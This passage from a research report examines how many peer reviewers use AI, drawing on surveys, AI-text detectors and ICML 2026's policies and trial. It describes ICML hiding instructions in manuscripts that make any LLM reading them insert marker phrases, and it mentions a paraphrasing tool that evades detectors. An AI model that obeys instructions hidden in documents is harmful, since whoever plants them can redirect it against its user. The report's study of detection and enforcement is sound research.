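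Software engineering is a useful comparison because its researchers often study AI tools as well as use them. Trinkenreich and colleagues surveyed researchers with recent papers in six leading conferences and journals, and collected 457 responses between June and September 2025. Of the 255 people who answered the question about reviewing, 81 (32%) reported having used generative AI to help review a paper. If everyone who skipped the question had never used AI to review, the share would fall to 18%.

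About half of the 81 used AI only to polish their reviews. Seven had it challenge or verify a review they had already written, six used it to summarise the paper, and four used it to check the paper's technical correctness. Only one described having it write a review from bullet points. Of the survey's respondents, 74% used generative AI in their research, so a good number of them seem to use it for research but not for reviewing. 56% disagreed that generative AI speeds up peer review. One respondent had tried it on about three papers and found that it focused on the formatting of the bibliography and missed fundamental problems.

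### Earlier and later figures from the industry

In 2024, the publisher Wiley reported a much lower rate. IOP Publishing notes that 12% of the researchers in Wiley's global survey used AI for "assistance in peer reviewing articles from other researchers". *How Are Researchers Using AI?* (Price, 2025) quotes *Nature*'s description of the sample as nearly 5,000 researchers in more than 70 countries. Wiley's figure is now mainly of historical interest, because fewer people used AI at the time. If it is a share of all researchers, it is also lower because it includes people who never review.

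Springer Nature, another large publisher, asked a different question in March 2025. According to Ng and colleagues, 78% of its 5,229 respondents had not used AI to produce an initial review report and would not consider it, so at most 22% had done so. At most 44% had asked an AI tool to clarify points about a manuscript. Both figures are compatible with Frontiers' 53%, because a reviewer who used AI only to polish a finished report would count toward the 53% but not toward either of them.

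Smaller surveys add little. Enago's *How AI Is Shaping Peer Review in 2025* (2025) draws on 124 answers from researchers, editors, publishers and reviewers. Enago, which provides editing services to authors, reports that 27% had used AI to polish review comments, 63% thought AI could be useful but hadn't tried it, 24% thought it had no place in peer review and 12% knew of no relevant tools. The last three figures add up to 99%, so the 27% must refer to a different set of people.

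Of the 2026 figures, Silverchair's looks most like a confirmation of Frontiers' result. When announcing its 2026 report on peer review, Silverchair stated that 53% of reviewers report using AI for peer review tasks. NISO (2026) repeats this as "over 50%" in its summary. Silverchair combined a survey of more than 2,000 reviewers, authors and editors with a literature review, but didn't specify in the announcement which of them produced the 53%. If the number comes from Silverchair's own survey, it is valuable support for Frontiers' result. But the exact match makes it quite possible that Silverchair took the number from the Frontiers whitepaper, in which case it adds no new evidence.

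The previous edition, Silverchair's *Future of Peer Review Report 2025* (2025), described AI adoption by "nearly one in five researchers". That figure is for researchers, while the later one is for reviewers, and the two may come from different studies, so they don't show that use nearly tripled in under a year.

### Why the results differ

| Survey | Date | Population | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
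| Wiley | 2024 | Nearly 5,000 researchers in over 70 countries | Use of AI for assistance in reviewing others' articles | 12% |
| Ng and colleagues | April–June 2025 | Recent reviewers for medical journals (1,058 answers) | Which AI chatbots they had used for peer review | 30% had used at least one |
| Frontiers | May–June 2025 | Reviewers among 1,645 researchers in 111 countries | How often they use AI tools when reviewing | 53% |
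| Trinkenreich and colleagues | June–September 2025 | Authors in leading software engineering venues (255 answers) | Whether they had used generative AI to help review a paper in the field | 32% |
| IOP Publishing | August 2025 | Recent reviewers and co-authors for its physical science journals (348 answers) | Whether they had ever used any AI tools to support peer review | 32% |
| Silverchair | Published 2026 | Reviewers; source of the figure unclear | Use of AI for peer review tasks | 53% |

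Timing probably explains much of the difference between Wiley's 12% and the later figures. It can't explain why Frontiers found 53% and Ng's team 30%, because the two surveys ran in the same weeks. IOP's survey ran later still, when use should have been slightly higher, if anything.

Region explains part of the gap, because Ng's team had few respondents from the places where Frontiers found the most AI use. Only 7% worked in the World Health Organization's Western Pacific region, which includes China and Japan, and 4% in Africa, against 39% in the Americas and 35% in Europe. If these four groups had used AI at the rates Frontiers found, with the North American rate applied to all of the Americas and the Chinese rate to the whole Western Pacific, about 43% of them would have been users. On that rough calculation, the regional mix accounts for about ten of the 23 points between the surveys.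 The gap is also smaller when the surveys are compared within roughly the same region. Ng's team found that 24% of respondents in the Americas had used AI in reviewing, and Frontiers found 31% in North America.

Region explains IOP's low figure less well. A third of the survey's respondents worked in India or China, so a shortage of Asian researchers is unlikely to be the reason.

Seniority doesn't fully explain the gap either. More than half of the medical reviewers were senior researchers, which would lower the overall rate. But Frontiers found a rate of 45% even among reviewers with more than 15 years' experience, higher than Ng's team found among its early-career respondents.

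Wording could explain some of the remaining difference. Ng's team asked only about chatbots, while Frontiers asked about "AI tools", a broader term. But IOP also asked about "any AI tools" and found 32%. Unlike the other two surveys, Frontiers asked how often reviewers used AI, so its figure may include people who had used it only once or twice.

Surveys found that about three in ten reviewers in medicine, the physical sciences and software engineering used AI. If those rates are right, reviewers in other fields would have to use it much more for the average across all fields to reach 53%. That is possible, but it would be surprising if software engineers, three-quarters of whom use generative AI in their research, used it much less for reviewing than most other reviewers do.

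Much of the difference therefore probably comes from whom each organiser invited and who replied. The three results near 30% are a reason to suspect that 53% was too high for reviewers in general in mid-2025. They aren't conclusive, because the surveys relied heavily on emailing published authors, and the two with known response rates got replies from fewer than one in 50 of the people invited. All three could share the same bias, and reviewers who hid their AI use would have lowered all these figures.

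Ng's team and Trinkenreich's both published their questionnaires and anonymised answers, so another researcher could reweight the figures by career stage or check how many people skipped a question. Frontiers' press release allows only rough calculations from regional totals. Testing the 53% properly would require the number of reviewers in each region, the spread of answers from "never" upwards, and the number of people invited.

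## What the text of submitted reviews shows

Surveys depend on what reviewers remember and will admit. Researchers can also look for signs of AI use in the reviews themselves, because language models favour certain words and phrasings. But the text can only reveal AI use in writing. If a reviewer asks a chatbot to explain a proof and then writes the report unaided, the text won't show it, although Frontiers would count that person as an AI user.

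Researchers have analysed the text in two ways. Some estimate how much of a large collection of reviews AI wrote, without identifying which reviews contain AI text. Others run a detector on each review and count how many it flags as AI-written.

### Estimating a share for a whole collection

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* that certain adjectives had suddenly become more common in reviews for ICLR 2024. "Meticulous" was almost 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before, and "commendable" almost ten times.

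A single "meticulous" proves nothing, since people use the word too, but its frequency across thousands of reviews is informative. Suppose it appears in 2 of every 1,000 sentences written by people and 42 of every 1,000 written by AI (both numbers are invented). If it appears in 6 of every 1,000 sentences in a new collection, the share of AI sentences, α, must satisfy

(1 − α) × 2 + α × 42 = 6,

which gives α = 0.1. About 10% of the sentences came from AI, though nobody can say which ones.

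Liang's team did this for all non-technical adjectives at once. They took human-written text from ICLR reviews for 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT, and made AI text by giving an LLM papers to review along with the conference's instructions. In each set they counted how often every adjective appeared. They could then calculate how probable the adjectives in any sentence x would be if a person had written it, P(x), or if AI had, Q(x). They modelled a new collection as the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ and chose the α that maximises

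L(α) = Σ log((1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all the sentences. Most sentences are about equally likely under P and Q and barely affect the result. The estimate depends on the few that are much likelier under one than the other.

The team tested the method on mixtures of human and AI text in known proportions. For three conferences whose reviews predate ChatGPT, its estimates of the AI share were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. The team also tried detectors that label each piece of text separately, and the best of these was off by as much as 11.2 points.

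In real reviews, the estimated share of sentences that AI had written or substantially changed rose from 1.6% at ICLR 2023 to 10.6% at ICLR 2024. Reviewers for the 2023 conference finished before ChatGPT came out, so the 1.6% is probably mostly error. At NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, the share rose from 1.9% to 9.1%. It was highest, at 16.9%, at EMNLP, a conference on language processing whose reviewers may have known LLMs better than most. The team found no significant increase at 15 journals in the *Nature* family.

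These figures describe roughly the first year of ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. The method needs regular updating because newer language models may use different adjectives and reviewers may learn to delete the suspicious ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, have since applied the same method to later ICLR and NeurIPS reviews.

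Liang and colleagues also tested which kinds of AI use affect their estimate. When they had ChatGPT correct only typos and grammar in human reviews, the estimate barely changed. When they reduced human reviews to outlines and had an LLM expand them, the method counted the result as AI text. The 10.6% could therefore include many reviews in which a chatbot only wrote up a person's judgements. The team did not think many reviewers were having ChatGPT write entire reviews.

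The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, which fits the idea that reviewers use AI to cope with their workload. It was also higher among reviewers who rated their confidence as low. The team could not tell whether time pressure and low confidence caused the AI use, or whether reviewers who used AI also tended to finish late and feel unsure.

The 10.6% is also a share of sentences, not of reviews. It could mean that AI wrote one review in ten from start to finish, or that every reviewer let it write one sentence in ten. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate by Latona and colleagues that at least 15.8% of reviews for the same conference were AI-assisted. Both figures can be right if AI wrote only part of many of those reviews.

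### Classifying one review at a time

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. For *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Siyuan Shen and Kai Wang trained one detector for the ICLR conference and another for the journal *Nature Communications*. The human examples were reviews from 2021. For the AI examples, they asked the language model DeepSeek Reasoner to review papers in a natural style. They then ran the detectors, without further training, on reviews from 2022 to 2025, using about 500 randomly chosen papers per year.

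| Year | ICLR reviews flagged as AI-generated | *Nature Communications* reviews flagged as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% (2 of 1,937) | 0% (0 of 348) |
| 2023 | 0% (0 of 1,887) | 0.3% (1 of 287) |
| 2024 | 7.3% (133 of 1,818) | 1.7% (8 of 460) |
| 2025 | 20.0% (392 of 1,961) | 12.3% (50 of 406) |

The two columns cover slightly different periods. ICLR's reviewers write in the autumn before the conference, so the 20.0% for 2025 is for reviews from late 2024, about half a year before the Frontiers survey. The *Nature Communications* figures are for calendar years, and the sharpest rise came between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. The journal therefore seems to have lagged the conference by about a year. This could explain why Liang's team found nothing in the *Nature* journals, since their data ended before the rise began.

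The strongest part of this evidence is that the ICLR detector flagged only two of 3,824 reviews for 2022 and 2023, so it rarely mistakes ordinary human reviews for AI text. Shen and Wang used the same detector every year, so a change in the software can't explain the rise. Any drift in people's own writing towards the style of chatbots would hardly be enough to take the share flagged from almost zero to a fifth in two years.

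The exact percentages are less reliable. The detectors classified all the 2021 reviews correctly, but they had been trained on those reviews, so the test was easy. Every AI example came from one model and one prompt, so the detectors may miss reviews written with ChatGPT or Gemini. The journal sample is also small. With 50 of 406 reviews flagged, the usual margin of error is about three percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 9% to 15.5%.

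The detectors can also only classify a review as human or AI, although many reviews are a mixture. Shen and Wang interpret their percentages as the share of reviews with strong signs of AI and little human editing, and they expect the share with any AI assistance to be higher. For ICLR 2024, they estimate 7.3%, less than half of Latona's 15.8%. Because the estimates for one conference differ this much, they are better evidence of a trend than of the exact level of AI use.

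### Pangram's scan of ICLR 2026

In November 2025, ICLR authors began complaining on social media about reviews that looked machine-written. One had received a review with 40 AI-generated questions. The researcher Graham Neubig offered a bounty to anyone who would analyse all the reviews, and Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection, did so. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) reported that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that over half had some AI involvement. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gave the total as 75,800 reviews.

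The 21% is close to Shen and Wang's 20.0% for the previous year's conference, but the two detectors use different cutoffs, so the figures don't show that AI use had levelled off.

Pangram used a model called EditLens, which sorts texts into five categories: fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. As a check, the company ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022. EditLens labelled about one in 1,000 of them as lightly edited, one in 5,000 as moderately edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated.

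A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as AI-written. If people had written all 75,800 ICLR reviews, a detector with a rate of 0.5% would still flag 379 of them. At one in 10,000, the rate Pangram reports for fully human text, it would flag about eight. An error of 379 hardly affects an estimate of 15,899, but up to 379 reviewers would be wrongly accused of misconduct.

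Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, because conferences have more reason to buy a detector if more reviews are AI-generated. Its home page, *AI Detector*, advertises accuracy above 99.9%, and Emi ended the report by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. But the company published its label for every review, which let outsiders look for mistakes.

The commentary *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that Pangram's detector also seems to have missed some clearly AI-generated reviews. It describes others that could be recognized without a detector, including one whose author had pasted in the chatbot's introductory remarks. Another reviewer complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because the LLM could not read the figures.

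ICLR responded within days of the complaints. Its rules allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The organisers said they would use detectors only to decide which reviews area chairs should examine. Reviewers whose reports contained false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected.

ICLR explained in its later retrospective that it had run two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated a flag as one sign of low quality, much as they would a very short review. The organisers did not want to punish a reviewer who had used an LLM for the writing if the judgements were sound. They did not say how many reviews both detectors had flagged, so there is no official figure to compare with Pangram's.

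Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false positives, but how much depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human reviews and their errors are unrelated, both will flag 0.0025% of human reviews, or about two in 75,800. If both misclassify the same style of writing, adding the second detector prevents few false positives.

### Why polished reviews are hard to classify

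Pangram's check on the 2022 reviews tested how well its detector recognises text produced without AI. It could not show how the detector classifies reviews that a person wrote and a chatbot then polished, which is how most reviewers in the smaller surveys described using AI.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested this directly. They started with 3,499 conference reviews from 2017 or earlier, before reviewers had chatbots, and had LLMs produce several kinds of review for the same papers. The LLMs wrote some reviews from only the paper and the conference's guidelines, and others from a prompt with extra reviewing advice. They also expanded key points taken from human reviews, and polished human reviews without changing their content. The team put another 2,000 reviews through a tool designed to evade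 detection, which brought the collection to 50,156 reviews.

They ran two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, and three free ones on the collection. The table shows how often the two commercial detectors and Fast-DetectGPT, the best of the free ones, labelled a review as AI-generated. The AI text in these tests came from a varied set of mostly newer models and prompts.

| How the review was produced | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
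|---|---|---|---|
| AI, from the paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
| AI, with extra reviewing advice | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |
| AI, expanding a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| A person, then polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| A person alone | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The bottom row supports Pangram's claim that it rarely labels purely human writing as AI-generated, although the old reviews may have been in the detectors' training data, which would make the test easier. The row above it shows a problem for conferences that let reviewers polish their reviews with AI. If 20,000 reviewers each polished one review this way, Pangram would label about 620 of the reviews as AI-generated.

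Polished text is hard to classify because detectors examine the wording, which polishing changes. Many detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since LLMs tend to choose likely words. Suppose a reviewer writes "they dropped a quarter of the patients, can't trust the effect". A chatbot might turn this into "the exclusion of 25% of participants raises concerns about the validity of the reported effect". The judgement is still the reviewer's, but nearly every word now comes from the model. The chatbot could have written the same sentence if it had found the problem itself.

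Reviews are also short, averaging about 350 words in Saha and colleagues' collection, and Pangram mostly scores a review of that length as a single piece of text. It divides a full paper into many pieces, so one mistake affects the score less. Even for papers, a score of 100% indicates substantial AI use in many parts of the text, not that AI wrote all of it, as NeurIPS (2026) explained when it used Pangram on submissions to one of its tracks.

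The error rate also depends on which chatbot the reviewer used, which a conference can't know in advance. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 but 5.5% of those polished by a version of Qwen, a Chinese open model. Saha's team also trained their own classifiers on peer reviews. One wrongly flagged 1.4% of polished reviews when its training data covered all the chatbots, but 11.5% of those polished by a Qwen model that was left out of its training data.

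An LLM asked to polish a review can also add points the reviewer didn't intend to make. This sometimes happened when Saha's team attached the manuscript, left out the instruction to preserve the content, or set a generous word limit. Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews polished under these looser conditions as AI-generated.

On these results, careful polishing can't explain much of the 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram flagged. Even if people had written all 75,800 reviews and carefully polished every one, a rate of 3.1% would produce about 2,350 false flags, far fewer than 15,899. Looser polishing could account for more. If a third of the reviews had been polished that way (an invented share), Pangram would have flagged about 5,000 of them, or almost seven percentage points of the 21. Reviews that an LLM expanded from a person's notes could account for even more, because Pangram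 labels over 90% of them as AI-generated. Saha and colleagues therefore think that the 21% probably includes many reviews of mixed authorship. It is a better guide to how many reviews got their text mainly from AI than to how many got their judgements from it.

Pangram's estimate that over half of the reviews had some AI involvement may be too low. In Saha's tests, Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human. If it missed light polishing as often at ICLR, many more reviewers used AI than the scan detected. Reviewers can also hide AI use deliberately. After the team ran fully AI-generated reviews through a paraphrasing tool called Undetectable AI, the share that Pangram labelled as AI-generated fell from 100% to 44.6%, though it labelled most of the others as mixed. The three free detectors classified every paraphrased review as human.

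Newer detectors analyse more than wording. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares the points a review makes with those in AI-generated reviews of the same paper, because a chatbot tends to raise the same objections each time. It correctly identified about 91% of AI-generated reviews and 92% of polished human reviews, but it mistook 35% of purely human reviews for polished ones. Li, Duarte and Li (2026) developed the idea further in *PeerReveal* and trained their detector on reviews that another model had written to fool it. On a deliberately difficult test covering several fields, this raised its score from about 71 to 82 out of 100, where 100 would mean sorting every review correctly as human, AI-rewritten or AI-generated. The detector still makes too many errors to be the only evidence for accusing anyone. Another new detector, *SnapJudge* (2026), frequently labels polished human reviews as AI.

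Conferences can hide instructions in manuscripts that make a chatbot leave recognisable phrases in its review, so that they can detect chatbot use without judging style. ICML, another large machine learning conference, did this in 2026.

### From the share of reviewers to the share of reviews

Frontiers found that 53% of reviewers use AI, while the detectors flagged 12% of reviews at *Nature Communications* and about 20% at ICLR. Frontiers counted people and the detectors counted reviews, so these figures need not conflict. If all reviewers write the same number of reviews, then

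share of reviews with AI-written text = share of reviewers who use AI × share of those who use it for writing × share of their reviews in which they do so.

Frontiers' survey gives 53% for the first term and, if the figure refers to AI users, 59% for the second. Nobody has measured the third. With an invented value of one third, the result is

0.53 × 0.59 × 0.33 ≈ 10%.

The result is close to the 12.3% that Shen and Wang found at *Nature Communications*, but this doesn't confirm either number, because the result depends on a guess about how often reviewers who write with AI do so. The share would be 31% if they did so in every review and 3% if they did so in one review out of ten. The 59% also includes people who only polish their reports with AI, and detectors miss many of those reports.

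Even if the third term is 100%, the formula limits the share of reviews with AI-written text to 31%, the share of reviewers who use AI for writing. Pangram's estimate that 21% of ICLR's reviews were fully AI-generated is below that limit, but its estimate that over half had some AI involvement is above it. If the higher estimate is roughly right, ICLR's reviewers must have used AI for writing much more than Frontiers' respondents said they did. That is plausible, since ICLR's reviewers are mostly AI researchers and wrote their reviews several months after the survey. Some of Frontiers' respondents may also have hidden their use. Alternatively, Pangram may have counted too many reviews.

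The same share of AI-generated reviews at ICLR could come from very different numbers of reviewers. The conference's 18,054 reviewers wrote a little over four reviews each, and Pangram flagged 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated. If the reviewers responsible used AI to generate all their reviews, there were about 3,800 of them, or 21% of all reviewers. If each did so only once, there were 15,899, or 88%. The organisers know who submitted each review, so they could calculate the actual figure.

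## One conference measured several ways: ICML 2026

The surveys and text scans described so far covered different reviewers at different times, so when their results disagree, the cause could be the method or the people studied. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) removes much of this uncertainty by studying a single conference, the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The researchers surveyed its reviewers, ran a detector on a sample of the reviews, and reported how many reviews contained a hidden marker that the organisers used to catch rule-breakers. They also ran an experiment to test whether the conference's rules on AI affected the reviews. The team included all four of ICML's programme chairs, which gave it access to data that outsiders rarely see.

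ICML 2026 took place in Seoul in July. It received 24,661 papers, nearly four times as many as in 2023, and had 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs. It accepted 26.6% of the papers.

### Two sets of rules

ICML banned all use of LLMs in reviewing in 2025. For 2026 it adopted two policies. The conservative policy kept the ban, with an exception for LLMs built into ordinary tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work, and to polish a review they had written. They could upload the manuscript if the LLM's operator did not train on it and limited how long it kept the data.

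Under the permissive policy, reviewers still had to judge the paper themselves. ICML did not let them ask an LLM for a summary of the paper, its strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, an outline of the review or a full review. If the painkiller trial had gone to ICML, its reviewer could have asked a chatbot to explain a statistical method and tidy her prose, but she could not have asked it whether the trial had any flaws.

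The chairs chose two policies because researchers were divided. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey sent to 500 past reviewers, of whom 74 replied. About 40% of the 74 strongly preferred a ban when reviewing, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. When 16,824 reviewers made the actual choice a few months later, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and 50% were happy with either. The 24-point gap in support for the ban is about twice the margin of error for 74 replies. The questions were not identical, and people with strong objections to AI may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

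Authors could require the ban for their own papers, and did so for 29% of them. Any author who did this also had to be willing to review under the ban. The organisers then gave each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed, and nobody who insisted on the permissive policy was put under the ban. About 63% of reviewers ended up under the ban.

Most of these reviewers had therefore agreed to work without an LLM. ICML displayed the policy in their accounts and on the first page of every paper. On the review form, ICML also made them affirm that they had followed the policy and reminded them that a violation could get their own papers rejected.

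### Three measures of the same reviewers

The three methods gave very different results.

| Method | What it counts | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who reported using an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Pangram's detector | Reviews not classified as human-written, from reviewers assigned to a policy at random | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Hidden marker | Reviews containing the marker | about 1.5% | about 2.9% |

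Kim and colleagues ran the survey from 5 to 19 July 2026, more than two months after the conference announced its decisions. Of the 732 respondents who had reviewed under the ban, 165 admitted using an LLM. They had affirmed on their review forms that they had not used one, so probably few of them were exaggerating.

The 22.5% is probably too low, because the team did not invite reviewers whom the marker had caught. If it left out all 506 of them, including them would raise the rate to about 26%. Reviewers who had won ICML's Gold award for good reviewing made up 41% of respondents but 25% of all reviewers, and adjusting for this raised the rate only to 23.3%.

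Another 124 respondents were unsure which policy they had been under. The survey's totals imply that at least 78 of them had used an LLM. Some may have forgotten their policy, and others may not have wanted to admit breaking it. If all 124 had been under the ban, the rate would be at least 28%.

The detector found much more AI use. Of 500 reviews from reviewers whom the team had randomly placed under the ban, Pangram classified only 48.2% as human-written and the rest as AI-generated or mixed. In a separate sample, the human-written share was 59.0% for reviewers who had asked for the ban and 47.4% for those who were willing to accept either policy.

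A detector should normally find less AI use than a survey answered honestly, because it misses any use that leaves no trace in the text. It did under the permissive policy, but under the ban, the detector's figure was more than twice the survey's. Counting reviews rather than reviewers can't explain this gap. If every reviewer writes the same number of reviews and 52% of the reviews contain AI text, then at least 52% of the reviewers must have submitted some.

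Detector errors can't easily explain it either. If the survey were right and the 22.5% had used AI in all their reviews, Pangram must have misclassified almost four in ten reviews by everyone else. When Saha and colleagues tested Pangram, it labelled no purely human reviews as AI-generated or mixed. Even if those tests were easy, an error rate close to 40% would be very surprising.

Some reviewers may have used a grammar checker with a built-in LLM, which the rules allowed, and honestly answered that they had not used an LLM. Pangram might have labelled their reviews as mixed. This probably explains only part of the gap, because Saha and colleagues found that light edits of this kind didn't cause the false alarms that heavier polishing did.

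The most likely explanation is that many reviewers who broke the ban either ignored the survey or denied using an LLM. Only about 7% of reviewers took part. The survey was anonymous, but the organisers who sent it had rejected hundreds of papers over the same offence four months earlier.

### The hidden marker and its penalties

For the marker, the organisers added instructions to each manuscript that human readers would not normally see. These were instructions for any LLM given the manuscript by a reviewer to include two phrases, chosen at random for that paper, in its output. The organisers then searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match, for instance to rule out reviewers who had noticed the instructions and were commenting on them.

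A match is very strong evidence. The chairs calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the method would wrongly flag even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban.

The marker can only reveal reviewers who gave the manuscript to an LLM and used its output in their review, not those who asked a chatbot to explain a method or polish their own draft. The LLMs also sometimes ignored the instructions, although most followed them over 80% of the time in the organisers' tests. The 1.5% is therefore a minimum for one serious kind of violation, while Pangram's 52% is an uncertain estimate of the share of reviews that contain any AI text.

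The method flagged 2.9% of the reviews under the permissive policy, almost twice the rate under the ban. The permissive policy allowed reviewers to upload manuscripts to an LLM, and the organisers took no action on these reviews. But the instructions only affect text that an LLM produces after reading the manuscript, so some of the flagged reviewers had probably let the LLM write more than the rules allowed.

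Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers found 795 reviews by 506 people that violated the ban. Those people were about 4.5% of the reviewers under the ban, three times the share of reviews flagged, because most of them were caught on only one or two of their reviews. Only 51 had the marker in more than half of their reviews.

These figures also give a first indication of what share of their reviews AI users write with AI, which was only a guess in the previous section's comparison of surveys and detectors. Reviewers under the ban wrote just under five reviews each, and those caught had an average of 1.6 flagged, or about a third. The true share for these 506 people could be higher, since the marker misses some AI text. But the share for AI users in general could be lower, because reviewers who used an LLM often were more likely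 to be caught.

The organisers deleted all 795 reviews. They also removed the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged from the reviewer pool, and deleted the rest of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who had to review in return for submitting papers. The organisers rejected 497 of their papers, about 2% of all submissions, even if the co-authors had not broken any rule. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows this penalty regardless of a paper's merit.

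The penalties also made work for people who had done nothing wrong. Area chairs had to replace deleted reviews, and some of the rejected papers had already received a full set of reviews. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* reports one such paper among those assigned to its author. The chairs stressed that they had judged only whether reviewers broke a rule they had agreed to, not the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

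Researchers disagree about whether organisers should use hidden markers. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" and were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without doing any work. When NeurIPS used a similar method later in the year, the computer scientist Sören Auer objected to "treating your reviewers as suspects". Auer had initially rejected a NeurIPS paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions, which shows that a marker can harm innocent authors even if it never wrongly accuses a reviewer.

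### What reviewers used LLMs for

Kim and colleagues received 1,486 valid responses, including 1,311 from reviewers and 160 from area chairs. Of the reviewers, 50.5% had used an LLM at some point in the review process. ChatGPT accounted for 53% of the tools they named, Claude for 23%, and Gemini for 15%.

Among the reviewers who used an LLM, 73.8% had it edit or polish their text, 66.5% used it to understand the paper, and 37.5% used it to look into related work. The permissive policy allowed all three uses. Polishing was also the most common use in the smaller surveys of physical scientists and software engineers, but ICML's reviewers were much more likely to use an LLM to understand the paper.

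Many reviewers went further. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that the rules explicitly forbade:

- 24.2% had an LLM brainstorm feedback, questions or edge cases.
- 16.2% had it draft an outline or parts of the review.
- 14.8% had it identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses.

The true share who broke the rules may be higher. ICML did not let reviewers ask AI for a summary of the paper, but the survey had no option for summaries. A reviewer who had requested one might have ticked "understanding the paper", which counted as allowed. The team also couldn't tell from the tools' names whether reviewers had used ones that met the privacy requirements.

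The rules did not clearly cover some other common uses. Of the reviewers under the permissive policy, 40.7% had used an LLM to check technical correctness and 22.8% to expand notes into full text. Checking correctness is a large part of a reviewer's judgement, but it can be as routine as asking whether a line of algebra is right. Such checks seem to have been much more common at ICML, where reviewers knew the tools well and could upload the manuscript, than among Frontiers' respondents (around 19%).

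Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about what was acceptable. One relied on an LLM more than intended because of "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load". Another may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", which the permissive policy was meant to prevent. A reviewer who asks an LLM an innocent question about a paper may get an opinion of the paper in the answer and find that opinion hard to forget.

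Among reviewers who did not use an LLM and explained why, 61.7% cited the rules. About 22% wanted to preserve their independence or sense of responsibility, a similar share did not trust an LLM to do the work, and 12% had no need for one. Some objected on principle, however good the tools became, including one who wrote that "peer review is the responsibility of peers, and not machines". Others worried about confidentiality, or about authors starting to write papers for LLMs instead of people. Since most cited the rules, some would presumably have used an LLM if ICML had allowed it.

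Area chairs had received no specific guidance on LLMs, and 46.9% of those surveyed had used one, mostly to polish their writing or to combine the views of several reviewers. AI can therefore influence a decision even if no reviewer uses it, and none of the three measures of reviewers would detect this.

Reviewers and area chairs largely agreed on what should be allowed in future. They strongly supported the three uses the permissive policy allowed, but were much less willing to let an LLM draft a review or assess a paper's originality. At least 93% of every group, including reviewers who hadn't used an LLM, would allow LLM use for at least one task. Just over half, 53.9%, supported a trial of clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, like those at AAAI-26, though many of them wanted authors to be able to choose.

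Respondents were more divided about what to do if reviewers ignored the rules. Some wanted a complete ban, because they expected any permitted use to expand. Others thought unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors", and preferred to hold reviewers responsible for the quality of their reports.

### What the experiment tested

Comparing reviewers who chose different policies can't show what effect the policies had, because people who choose a ban may review differently anyway. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people or papers to conditions by chance so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the condition. ICML had announced that it might assign some policies at random.

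The team first randomised the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy. It moved 1,686 of them to the ban, so only reviewers under the ban could review them. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive policy and could have reviewers from either group.

It also randomly assigned policies to reviewers chosen from those who were happy with either one and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive policy. The ban applied to 1,008 of them and the permissive policy to 912. Of the papers they reviewed, 940 had at least one reviewer from each group, which let the team compare reviews of the same paper written under different rules.

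The policies had almost no effect on the papers' acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of those that stayed under the permissive policy. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the reviewers' confidence in their assessments was almost identical. When the two groups of reviewers assessed the same paper, their scores differed by an average of 0.002 points.

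Reviews were two or three sentences longer under the permissive policy. The difference was 250 characters (about 7%) in the comparison of papers and 199 characters (about 5.5%) in the comparison of reviewers.

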